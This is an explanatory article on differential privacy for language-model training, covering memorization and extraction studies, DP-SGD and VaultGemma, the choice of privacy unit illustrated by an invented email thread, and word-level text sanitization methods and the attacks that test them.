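# Tokens, Users and Corpora: What Counts as a Private Record in Language-Model Training Data

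## Language models, memorization and differential privacy

Private language modelling is a branch of machine-learning research that aims to build models that learn from text written by or about people without revealing any individual piece of that text. The usual tool is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one record in a dataset can change the result of a computation. In a table, a record is a row, which usually represents one person. Running text has no such built-in units, so someone has to divide it into records before the guarantee means anything. A record might be a single word, a document or all the text by one author.

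### Tokens and the training loss

Before a language model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Google's tokenizer for its Gemini and Gemma models has a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The model assigns each entry a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. It generates text by picking a token from that distribution, appending it and repeating the process.

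The same probabilities can score text that already exists. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write the probability of a passage as a product with one factor per token, each factor depending on everything before it. Training works with the negative logarithm of that product, which turns it into a sum. Saha and Sinha (2025), in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, give the resulting loss for a sequence x of n tokens:

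L(x) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The probability of the whole text is their product, 1/256. The loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08 + 1.39, or about 5.55, and the third token contributes the most because it was the least expected. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gave every token probability 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

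Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce this loss. The first stage, pre-training, uses a huge general collection; Sinha and colleagues used 13 trillion tokens of web documents, code and science articles. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set chosen for a purpose, such as a hospital's notes or a company's support chats. Both stages normally use the same loss. Many privacy researchers protect only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues object that this leaves the pre-training data exposed, since private fine-tuning does not erase what the model learned earlier.

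### Memorization

A language model must retain some of its training data to be useful. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) compares two examples. In the first, a model asked for the capital of Rhode Island answers Providence. In the second, a model given a prompt that begins with the name John Doe fills in his real phone number and address. Both completions come from the training data, but only the second reveals someone's personal information, and that information has no obvious use in predicting other text. Useful and harmful memorization are hard to separate in general. Neel and Chang also describe theoretical work showing that accurate prediction may require some memorization when the data contain many rare cases.

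Cooper and colleagues distinguish memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a training sequence if it gives that sequence an unusually high probability. Extraction is narrower because it requires the model to output the sequence when someone prompts it. The standard test gives the model the opening of a training document, commonly 50 tokens, and checks whether the model continues it word for word.

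Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, ran this test on three models with public training data, including OLMo 3 32B, whose corpus holds about 6 trillion tokens. They checked every output against the full corpus. When the prompt was a real opening from the corpus, between 0.14% and 0.52% of outputs were verbatim copies at least 50 tokens long, compared with at most 0.03% when it was an ordinary sentence from outside the corpus. With no prompt, OLMo 3 reproduced more training text than it did under attack, but most of the text that models produced this way was duplicated licences, code and templates, which people would not normally consider private.

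Memorization rates vary a good deal with the data and the test. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. Models also memorize fine-tuning data, where private text is most likely to appear. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) counts a sequence as memorized if the model's continuation closely overlaps the true one. By this measure, a small model memorized 1.9% of sequences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 7.2% of sequences of program code. Requiring an exact match would have cut the count to about a third.

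Some apparent copying is only good prediction. Cooper and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 32B to produce the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced 7.54% of the continuations from its training data, but it also reproduced continuations outside that data roughly 24% as often. About a quarter of the apparent hits were therefore not evidence of memorization. In their work on books, a 50-token passage could count as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B at a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, because comparable unseen text had an even lower probability. Sampling would practically never produce such a passage, so the absence of training text from a model's outputs does not show that the model has memorized none.

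This limits the reassurance from Google's own audits. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) both report no personal information in the outputs that the auditors had classed as memorized. An automatic detector checked only outputs produced by one kind of prompt, so the result is reassuring about that kind of prompt but does not cover attacks the auditors did not try. A low average rate also does not help a person whose address does appear in an output.

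### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other end. It is a condition on the training procedure, and it bounds the success of every possible attack at once, including attacks nobody has invented. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, as the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) recounts. The version now in common use has two parameters. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, state it this way: a randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

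Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the whole training run and its output is the finished model. Training must involve randomness, since otherwise there would be no probabilities to compare. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. Under the most common convention, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Some researchers instead replace the record with a different one, which makes the guarantee about twice as strong at the same ε. Published values of ε are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention. Either dataset can be D, so the bound holds in both directions.

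Let S be the set of models that would lead a given attacker to conclude that the record was in the training data. The formula then caps the attacker's true positive rate at e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can detect the record at most about 2.7% of the time when it is present. This holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

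A survey technique from 1965 makes ε more concrete. Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* describes a version in which a respondent facing an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and the second flip determines their answer. The probability of saying yes is 75% if the true answer is yes and 25% if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

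An output can multiply the odds that a record was present by at most e^ε. The table applies this bound, with δ set to zero, to an attacker who starts undecided and to one who starts with a slight suspicion.

| ε | Largest likelihood ratio, e^ε | A suspicion of 50% can rise to | A suspicion of 1% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
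| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

The other parameter, δ, is an allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0, so in a dataset of a million records, a δ of one in a million would permit one full disclosure on average. Researchers therefore usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

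Researchers disagree about how large ε may be. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that a survey respondent who tells the truth with probability 0.9997 satisfies ε = 8, which amounts to no protection, and it cites Dwork's recommendation to keep ε at or below 1. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, calls the privacy guarantee reasonable for machine learning at values up to 10 and strong at values up to 1.

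Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, explains why the yes-or-no survey can mislead. If the respondent chooses among 3,790 emoji instead of two answers, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time at ε = 1.1, and telling the truth 75% of the time requires an ε of about 9.3. Reconstructing a whole passage is more like guessing the emoji than guessing the yes-or-no answer. A test reported in the practitioners' guide is consistent with this: training at ε = 320, which is too large to give a meaningful formal guarantee, cut successful extraction fifteenfold. But the guide also reports that an attacker who knows the rest of the data, and only needs to learn whether one record was present, can do almost as well as the formula allows. A large ε may therefore be adequate against reconstruction but give almost no protection against an attacker testing for a single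 record.

### DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out. Ordinary gradient descent takes a batch of records and computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little the other way. DP-SGD changes what happens between the gradient and the move:

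1. Draw a random batch, in which each of the N records has the same small chance of appearing. Call the expected batch size B.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length, or norm.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
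6. Divide by B and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

In a model with two parameters and C = 1, a record whose gradient is (2.4, 3.2) has a gradient norm of 4, so the rule divides the gradient by 4. The result, (0.6, 0.8), has the same direction and a norm of 1. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has norm 0.5 and is left unchanged. After clipping, adding any record to the batch or removing it can change the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and noise on the scale of σ is meant to obscure a change of that size. Clipping the batch average instead would not be enough, because one extreme record could still determine the direction of the whole step.

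Each training step reveals a little about the data, and these privacy losses must be added up over many thousands of steps. Drawing batches at random reduces the total, since a given record is absent from most of them. Abadi and colleagues found a tighter way to add up the losses. With 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, their method guarantees an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run. The proof assumes that batches are drawn as in step 1. *How to DP-fy ML* notes that numerous papers instead shuffled their data into fixed batches and then reported an ε calculated for random ones, a mismatch that goes back to the 2016 experiments.

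Sinha and colleagues used differential privacy throughout the pre-training of VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model. Training ran for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, enough for the noise to average out, and ended with ε at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team then prompted the model with the openings of roughly a million training samples and detected no memorization, exact or approximate, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. However, VaultGemma scored 11.2 on a trivia test, compared with 39.8 for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size, and its developers put it about level with non-private models from five years earlier.

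Differential privacy does not specify what counts as a record, which could be a single token or twenty years of somebody's email. Abadi and colleagues say that the definition of neighbouring datasets depends on the application, and in their experiments a record was one image with its label. In a language model, a record is by default the run of tokens that fills one row of the batch. Engineers normally choose the row length for speed and memory, but it also determines what the guarantee protects. The practitioners' guide warns that rows of 32 tokens and rows of 128 give substantially different privacy at the same ε and δ. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 applies to a single row of 1,024 tokens. One row may hold several short documents, and a long document may spread over several rows. Some documents entered the training mixture as many as seven times, and the accounting treats each repeated row as a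 separate record.

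## What counts as one record in a body of text

One record of text usually means a token, a sequence, a document or everything one user wrote. An invented example shows how much depends on the choice.

Suppose a company trains a language model on its staff's email, which includes four messages about an employee called Ruth. Ruth writes to her colleagues Owen and Dina that she starts chemotherapy on Monday, and adds that the office alarm code is 4471. Owen replies to ask whether she needs a lift to the hospital. Ruth answers that her sister is driving her and that she should be back in June if the chemo goes well. Owen then asks Karl, who has seen none of these messages, to look after Ruth's clients until June because she has cancer.

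The table assumes that ε is small and that each email is a separate document. Its last row describes an ideal that nobody has put into practice.

| Privacy unit | Neighbouring datasets differ in | Hidden from an outsider | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | One token at one position | Whether Ruth wrote "Monday" or "Tuesday" | The illness, which many other words give away |
| Sequence | One fixed-length run of tokens | Anything that occurs only in that run | The illness, if the emails fell into different runs |
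| Document | One email | The alarm code | The illness, which every other email also points to |
| User | All the emails one person sent | The alarm code, the starting day and the sister's help | The illness, because Owen told Karl |
| Secret | Every passage that reveals one fact | The illness | Other facts, each of which is a secret of its own |

### Tokens and group privacy

If the token is the unit, two datasets are neighbours when they differ at only one position. An outsider who studies the trained model and already knows every other word in the company's email still cannot tell with confidence which word Ruth wrote at that position. Some methods achieve this by randomly replacing words in the text before training.

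The promise is narrow, because hiding the word "chemotherapy" achieves little when "hospital", "chemo" and "cancer" appear elsewhere in the thread. Even the alarm code 4471 is four records, because the tokenizer Google used for *VaultGemma* makes each digit a separate token.

Group privacy gives the guarantee for several records together. Take two datasets that differ in k records, and get from one to the other by changing one record at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε and then add δ. If the outcome has probability p at the start, two changes can raise it to at most

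e^ε · (e^ε · p + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · p + (1 + e^ε) · δ

Each further change multiplies everything by e^ε again and adds another δ. After k changes the terms in δ form a geometric series, so an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record becomes, for k records, a guarantee of

(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1))

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the numerator as e^(kε−1). This must be a misprint, because the formula should return the original δ when k = 1, but the printed version returns 0.58δ when ε is also 1.

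If ε is 1 per token, the four digits of the alarm code together have an ε of 4, and the likelihood ratio can reach about 55. An attacker undecided between two codes could become 98% sure of the right one. An attacker who considers all 10,000 codes equally likely could raise the probability of the right one only to about 0.5%. If Ruth's first email is 20 tokens long, the whole email has an ε of 20 and a likelihood ratio of up to 485 million, so the guarantee would not stop someone who had guessed the email's contents from confirming the guess.

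Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, consider guarantees for single words or sentences mostly inadequate for this reason. They see a possible exception for a password or social security number contained entirely in one record.

### Sequences and VaultGemma

DP-SGD treats each sequence as one record by default, and VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to that unit. Under VaultGemma's definition, neighbouring datasets differ in one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is present in one dataset and blank in the other.

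Ruth's thread would easily fit into one such row. If the company stored the thread as a single file, it could become one record, and the guarantee would cover all of it, including the illness. If the company stored the emails separately and shuffled them, they would probably end up in four different rows, each with some evidence of the illness. The text and the reported ε would be the same in both cases.

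According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model answers questions about it much as if it had never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain information about the fact, the model will generally be able to supply it. The developers considered the sequence a natural unit for their mixture of sources, but they say user-level protection would be better where the data map clearly to users. The technical report's introduction is less careful in presenting private pre-training as a way to keep any single document or user's data from having too much influence. A document that fills three sequences, or a user with three web pages, does not get the stated ε of 2.

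Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. Most of VaultGemma's sources supplied each document fewer than three times, but the maximum was seven. For a page that appeared seven times and filled one row each time, the group privacy formula gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which allows a likelihood ratio of 1.2 million. With 13 copies, the δ term exceeds 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. The formula holds for every differentially private algorithm, and an analysis specific to DP-SGD can give better figures, but the guarantee still weakens with repetition.

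Google's own test of VaultGemma detected no memorization, but it did not favour repeated text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi deliberately tested repeated text, using about 14,500 passages of 100 tokens that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They gave VaultGemma the first half of each passage, and it reproduced the second half exactly for 7.6% of passages in one attempt and 9.8% in five. Among models trained without differential privacy, Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size as VaultGemma, reproduced 10.7% in one attempt, and the larger Gemma 2 2B reproduced 10.9%.

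Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check how often it contained these passages. A fluent model can also complete some text it has never seen, but that does not explain one of their examples, in which VaultGemma correctly supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which is effectively random. Their results are compatible with Google's guarantee, which is weak for text that recurs in several rows. They also suggest that the noise still gives such text some protection, since VaultGemma reproduced about 30% less of it than the other two models.

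### Documents

A document is closer to what most people would call a record. Neighbouring datasets then differ in one whole email, article or forum post, and an outsider cannot learn anything that appears only in that document, such as the alarm code if only one email contains it.

Email often breaks that condition, because replies quote the message they answer and forwarded messages contain the original. Chua and colleagues used the Enron corpus, about half a million emails from employees of the energy company. They removed forwarded emails because the copied text complicated the privacy accounting. They also created a separate record for each recipient of an email. Under that rule, Ruth's message to Owen and Dina becomes two records with the same text, so an ε of 1 per record amounts to 2 for this email.

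Facts that recur in different words are a bigger problem. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's My Data Too* that protecting the text of a single email does little to protect information that appears across many of a person's emails, such as their religion or politics.

Keeping the document as the unit also takes some care during training. If software splits a long document over several rows, the guarantee for the document has to come from group privacy or a similar adjustment. Packing several short documents into one row causes a different problem, because they all contribute to a single gradient unless the software stops each document from influencing predictions in the next. Removing a document then changes that gradient instead of deleting it. Two gradients clipped to length C can differ by as much as 2C, so noise chosen to hide a change of C is too weak. Ponomareva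 and colleagues advise against packing when fine-tuning with standard private-training software.

Ponomareva and colleagues surveyed work on private synthetic text, which is artificial text produced under differential privacy to stand in for sensitive originals, and found that most papers do not discuss the unit they protect. They infer that the unit is one training example, but an example could be an entire Wikipedia article or a single paragraph of it. Cutting articles into paragraphs increases the number of records, which makes a given ε much easier to reach, but each record then covers less of the text. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore call comparisons of text quality across different units largely meaningless. The privacy claim is also hard to interpret when the unit is missing, because a reader who sees only "ε = 4" cannot tell whether it applies to a paragraph or to a person.

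### Users

Under user-level privacy, two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in everything one user contributed. For email, the simplest rule assigns each message to its sender. Suppose Ruth sent two emails that together reveal an alarm code, the day her treatment starts and that her sister is driving her. Taking Ruth out of the dataset removes both emails, so an outsider cannot learn any of these facts.

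A per-record guarantee can be far weaker than this for a person who wrote a lot. Chua and colleagues' Enron training set has 240,173 records. The median sender has 2 records, the mean is 13.2 and the maximum is 5,049. The table applies the group privacy formula to a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per record.

| Sender | Records | ε for all of them | δ for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
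| Close to the mean | 13 | 13 | 0.26 |
| Largest | 5,049 | 5,049 | Above 1 |

The median sender keeps a useful guarantee. For a sender with 13 records, δ is 0.26, which is much too large for a parameter meant to cover rare failures. With 15 records, δ exceeds 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. For the largest sender, the permitted likelihood ratio has 2,193 digits.

These figures are upper limits on what the model could reveal, not estimates of what it does reveal. Chua and colleagues get lower figures by using a tighter calculation designed for DP-SGD. Even so, the people who wrote the most get the weakest protection, although their email probably reveals the most about them.

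Training methods that treat the user as the unit give every sender the same ε, for instance by limiting how many emails each person contributes. But the Enron set has only about 18,000 senders, so each sender makes up a much larger share of the data than a single email does, and the noise has to hide a larger contribution. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning of large language models typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. A company may have that many users, but a project that treated each hospital as one unit would struggle to find enough hospitals. Some systems use a smaller unit, such as one user's data from one month, which leaves exposed whatever a person repeats month after month.

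User-level privacy also requires a record of who wrote what. Chua and colleagues used a second dataset, BookSum, which contains book summaries but does not name the authors, so they made each book the unit instead, with up to 266 records per book. Names or addresses in the data, when present, usually identify accounts. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, a person with two accounts might have an effective ε of 2 where the system guarantees 1, which is a modest loss. They recommend protecting users or larger groups whenever possible, and publishing any compromise along with the data.

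No version of this unit includes all the evidence of Ruth's illness. Ganesh and colleagues propose assigning each email to its recipients as well as its sender, which would add Owen's question about the hospital to Ruth's unit. His message to Karl would still be left out, because Ruth neither sent nor received it.

### Secrets

Brown and colleagues use a similar case to argue that no unit of data matches a secret. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, Bob asks about the custody of her children, and Bob later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves the divorce in Bob's, and deleting their whole conversation leaves it in Bob's conversation with Charlie. Bob's question about custody does not mention a divorce, but a reader who knows when such questions arise can infer one. A later remark that Alice is single might also reveal it, so the text alone does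 not show which messages contain the secret.

Any number of people can also know the same secret. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records about shell companies, and corresponded about them for over a year before publication. If a model had trained on their email with an ε of 1 per user, group privacy would give the investigation an ε of 300. The guarantee weakens as more people write about a fact, even though the fact may be just as sensitive. Removing duplicate text would not solve this, because the journalists' emails shared a subject but not necessarily any wording.

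Brown and colleagues say that the ideal would be secret-level privacy, in which neighbouring datasets differ in every passage that reveals a particular fact. But someone would have to find all those passages before training, and differential privacy is attractive largely because it avoids that kind of judgement. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that its authors intended for the public.

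Ponomareva and colleagues agree that secret-level privacy is unrealistic for now, but they argue that user-level protection suits secrets that stay within one person's text, such as a search history. Brown and colleagues concede this too, using the same example. For facts that spread a little further, Ponomareva and colleagues point to group privacy, which still gives a weaker guarantee when, for example, five relatives each write about one family member's medical condition.

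The protection group privacy gives depends on ε. Ruth's illness appears in the text of two people, so an ε of 1 per user becomes 2 for the pair, which still limits what an attacker can conclude. For the five relatives it becomes 5, and an attacker's suspicion of 50% can rise to 99.3%. Keeping the family's ε at 1 would require an ε of 0.2 per user. Ponomareva and colleagues report that researchers and companies commonly use values up to 10 per user, and at 10 group privacy adds almost no protection even for two people.

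A search history contains only what its owner typed, but that can include other people's secrets. If Owen searched for Ruth's name together with her illness, her secret would be in his history too. Whether a secret stays within one person's text therefore depends on the secret as well as on the type of corpus. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a clearer failure of user-level protection, in which many people paste the same confidential document into a chatbot. Protecting each user is then not much better than protecting each conversation separately.

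One of Brown and colleagues' examples is a weaker objection to user-level privacy than it first appears. In the Enron corpus, they found an email in which an employee gave a colleague the social security number of the employee's wife, who did not work there. Because the number belongs to someone outside the dataset, its ownership is hard to define. But if it occurs only in that employee's emails, a per-sender guarantee protects it as well as it protects the employee's own secrets, because the guarantee depends on who wrote the fact down, regardless of whom it concerns.

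Brown and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds however the records are related, that actual leakage is often lower than the proven limit, and that a person is better off if developers train with differential privacy than without it. But they object to the claim that the resulting model preserves privacy. For email this objection is sound, because people constantly write about one another. User-level privacy guarantees that the model will be almost the same whether or not the company trains on Ruth's emails. But even if she withheld every email she ever sent, the model could still learn from Owen's that she has cancer.

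## Treating every token as a sensitive record

A company that wants to protect the individual words in its email can replace words at random before training, so that nobody who receives the altered text can be sure what any original word was. It can instead train on the real text and add noise to the gradients, so that the finished model depends very little on any one token. Either approach can yield a small ε per token, but the protection for an author differs greatly between the two, even at the same ε.

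### Metric differential privacy

Random replacement is a form of local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own data before anyone else sees it. The coin-flip survey is an example. Local privacy treats any two possible inputs as neighbours, so a procedure M that replaces words must satisfy, for every pair of words x and x′ and every output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

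This requirement is severe when the vocabulary is large, as in the emoji survey. If all replacements are equally likely, "Monday" is as likely to become "giraffe" as "Tuesday", and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and an ε of 1, the original word is kept only 0.03% of the time.

Metric differential privacy relaxes the demand by letting the bound grow with the distance d between the two words:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

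Researchers first used this definition for location data, where a phone might hide which street its owner is on but not which country. For text, it makes words with similar meanings hard to tell apart but lets unrelated words remain distinguishable. If every pair of different words is at distance 1, the formula becomes the one for ordinary local privacy.

The distances come from a word embedding, which assigns each word a point in a space of, say, 50 or 300 dimensions and places words that occur in similar contexts close together. ε therefore depends on the scale of the embedding. Someone who multiplied every coordinate by ten could report an ε one tenth as large for the same procedure. In *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019) warn that their ε is not comparable with the ordinary one, and they do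 not claim privacy in the classical sense.

### Embedding perturbation and SanText

Feyisetan and colleagues replace each word separately, in four steps:

1. Look up the word's point in the embedding.
2. Draw a random direction, and a random length from a gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε, where n is the number of dimensions.
3. Move that far from the point in that direction.
4. Output the word whose point is nearest to the landing place, which may be the original word.

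The probability density of a displacement z is then proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖). By the triangle inequality, the distances from any landing place to two possible starting words differ by at most d, the distance between those words. The two densities therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(ε·d), which is the bound the definition requires. Step 4 uses only the landing place, so it cannot weaken the guarantee.

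To see what a given ε does in practice, the team ran the procedure 1,000 times on each word in a 50-dimensional embedding. At ε = 5, every word produced at least 300 different outputs, and no word stayed unchanged more than 500 times. Heavy noise turned "hockey" into words such as "futsal" and "broomball", while light noise turned it into "nhl" or left it unchanged. The procedure was designed for users who each submit one word, such as a survey answer, and the team did not try to extend the guarantee to everything a person writes.

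The average length of the noise is n/ε, so in 300 dimensions with ε = 3 it is 100. Yue, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, argue that noise of this size rarely lands near a suitable word. Their method, SanText, skips the noise and draws the replacement directly from the vocabulary:

Pr[M(x) = y] = e^(−ε·d(x, y)/2) / Σ e^(−ε·d(x, y′)/2), where y′ runs over the whole vocabulary

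Suppose Ruth writes "Chemotherapy starts Monday" and the vocabulary contains only those three words plus "radiotherapy", "begins" and "Tuesday". Let the distance be 2 between "chemotherapy" and "radiotherapy", 1 between "starts" and "begins" and between "Monday" and "Tuesday", and 6 between every other pair. With ε = 2, a candidate at distance d gets a weight of e^(−d). For "Monday" the weights are 1 for the word itself, 0.368 for "Tuesday" and 0.0025 for each of the other four. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.378, gives the probabilities.

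| Original word | Stays the same | Becomes its closest neighbour | Becomes any of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 87.3% | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| starts | 72.6% | 26.7% | 0.7% |
| Monday | 72.6% | 26.7% | 0.7% |

The whole sentence stays unchanged 46% of the time. Ruth has some privacy for the day and a little for the type of treatment, since the output "chemotherapy" is only 7.4 times as likely when she wrote "chemotherapy" as when she wrote "radiotherapy". But that output is 485 times as likely from "chemotherapy" as from "Monday", and the metric bound would allow a factor of about 163,000. A reader can therefore be nearly certain that the sentence concerns cancer treatment. The guarantee permits this because unrelated words are far apart in the metric.

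In a real vocabulary, thousands of distant words each get a small weight, and together they can outweigh the original word. Yue and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. On text rewritten with ε = 1, the classifier was right 51% of the time with either method, no better than guessing. At ε = 3, it reached 84% with SanText but only 53% with embedding perturbation, compared with 93% on the original text. With a different embedding, they suggest ε = 15 as a reasonable setting. At that setting, accuracy was about 81%, but the typical word stayed unchanged about 60% of the time.

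### The cost of length

Both methods replace each word independently. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, point out that the privacy loss therefore adds up, as in group privacy, so a loss of ε per word becomes nε for a text of n words.

Anyone who sets a total privacy budget, ε, for a whole text has to divide it among the tokens. Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2024), in *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy*, use the sentence "I think, therefore I am", which has six tokens including the comma. A total ε of 10 gives each token 1.67. If "I think" and "therefore I" each count as a single unit, there are four units and each gets 2.5. Grouping words into phrases therefore leaves more ε for each unit, but the total needed still grows with the length of the text.

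Ordinary emails are long enough to make this a serious problem. The Enron emails in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* by Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) average 77 words. The table assumes that different words are a distance of 1 apart.

| | ε per word | ε per email | Largest likelihood ratio for the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from the word | 1 | 77 | 2.8 × 10³³ |
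| Starting from the email | 0.013 | 1 | 2.7 |

With an ε of 77, an attacker who gave one version of the email a one in a trillion trillion chance of being the original could become almost certain of it. With an ε of 0.013 per word, the replacements would carry almost no information about the original. An answer to a yes-or-no question with that ε would be true 50.3% of the time.

Meisenbacher and colleagues gave every email in a test the same total ε and divided it evenly among the email's words. With a total of 77, each word had an ε of 7.7 in a ten-word email and 0.1 in a 770-word email. The formal guarantee was the same for every email, but each word in the short emails received far less noise, even though a short message can be just as private as a long one.

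Under the metric definition, the reported ε does not grow with length, because the distance between two texts is the sum of the distances between their words. Mattern and colleagues object that this only hides the growth. In their example, one writer says "Today I feel great" and another puts "today" at the end, so the two sentences differ at all four positions. If both writers add that they will get a coffee, still with "today" at opposite ends, the sentences differ at nine positions. The distance is likely to be larger, and so is the permitted likelihood ratio, even though the only difference in style is still the position of one word.

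Word-by-word replacement reveals the length of the original text. A 20-word email always becomes another 20-word text, so anyone who sees the output can rule out every original of a different length. The proofs therefore compare only texts with the same number of words.

### Attacks on rewritten text

An attack can fail even when the permitted likelihood ratio is huge, so Mattern and colleagues tested whether they could identify who wrote rewritten film reviews. They took ten prolific reviewers with about 1,000 reviews each and trained a classifier to tell them apart. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on the original reviews. After embedding perturbation at ε = 10, a classifier trained on original reviews scored 0.28, while one trained on reviews perturbed the same way scored 0.90. The second test is more realistic because an attacker who knows the method can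 produce such training data.

Stronger noise damaged the content more than it damaged the clues about authorship. At ε = 6 the second classifier still scored 0.58 on authorship, but the score for telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped from 0.71 to 0.22. Word-by-word replacement keeps the length and structure of every sentence, and earlier research cited by Mattern and colleagues had identified authors from syntax alone. The classifier also had more reviews per person to learn from than most attackers would.

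The method also damages grammar, because it chooses each word without regard to the others. Even at ε = 8, 17% of words changed part of speech. It also can't replace words missing from the embedding, because they have no point to move. Leaving them in place breaks the privacy guarantee, and deleting them changes the length of the text. Rare names and codes are the most likely to be missing, and they often need the most protection.

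Mattern and colleagues propose having a language model paraphrase the whole text instead. The paraphrases left a similar trace of authorship, scoring between 0.62 and 0.66, but kept more of the opinion, scoring 0.40 to 0.43. The privacy loss still grows with the number of tokens generated.

An attacker can also use a language model to try to undo the replacements. In the attack Meisenbacher and colleagues tested, the attacker knows the method and its ε and has a few texts similar to the target. The attacker rewrites three of these with the same method, gives a language model the three pairs of noisy and original text, and prompts it to restore the target. One original email was about a weekend in Bolinas and dinner with David and Nina. After embedding perturbation at ε = 1 per word, GPT-4o mini turned the noisy text into a story about Collingwood fans and a prosciutto party. At ε = 20, the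 names Bolinas, David and Nina all survived the perturbation, and the model built a mostly wrong but recognizable message around them.

The team then measured how often a classifier could identify which of 28 people had sent an email. It was right for 38% of the original emails. The table gives the results for embedding perturbation, before and after GPT-4o mini restored the text.

| ε per word | ε per email | Classifier trained on original emails: before → after | Classifier trained on emails processed the same way: before → after |
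|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 7.0% → 9.9% | 20.9% → 12.7% |
| 10 | 770 | 11.9% → 23.1% | 28.4% → 25.5% |
| 20 | 1,541 | 14.7% → 29.5% | 33.3% → 31.2% |

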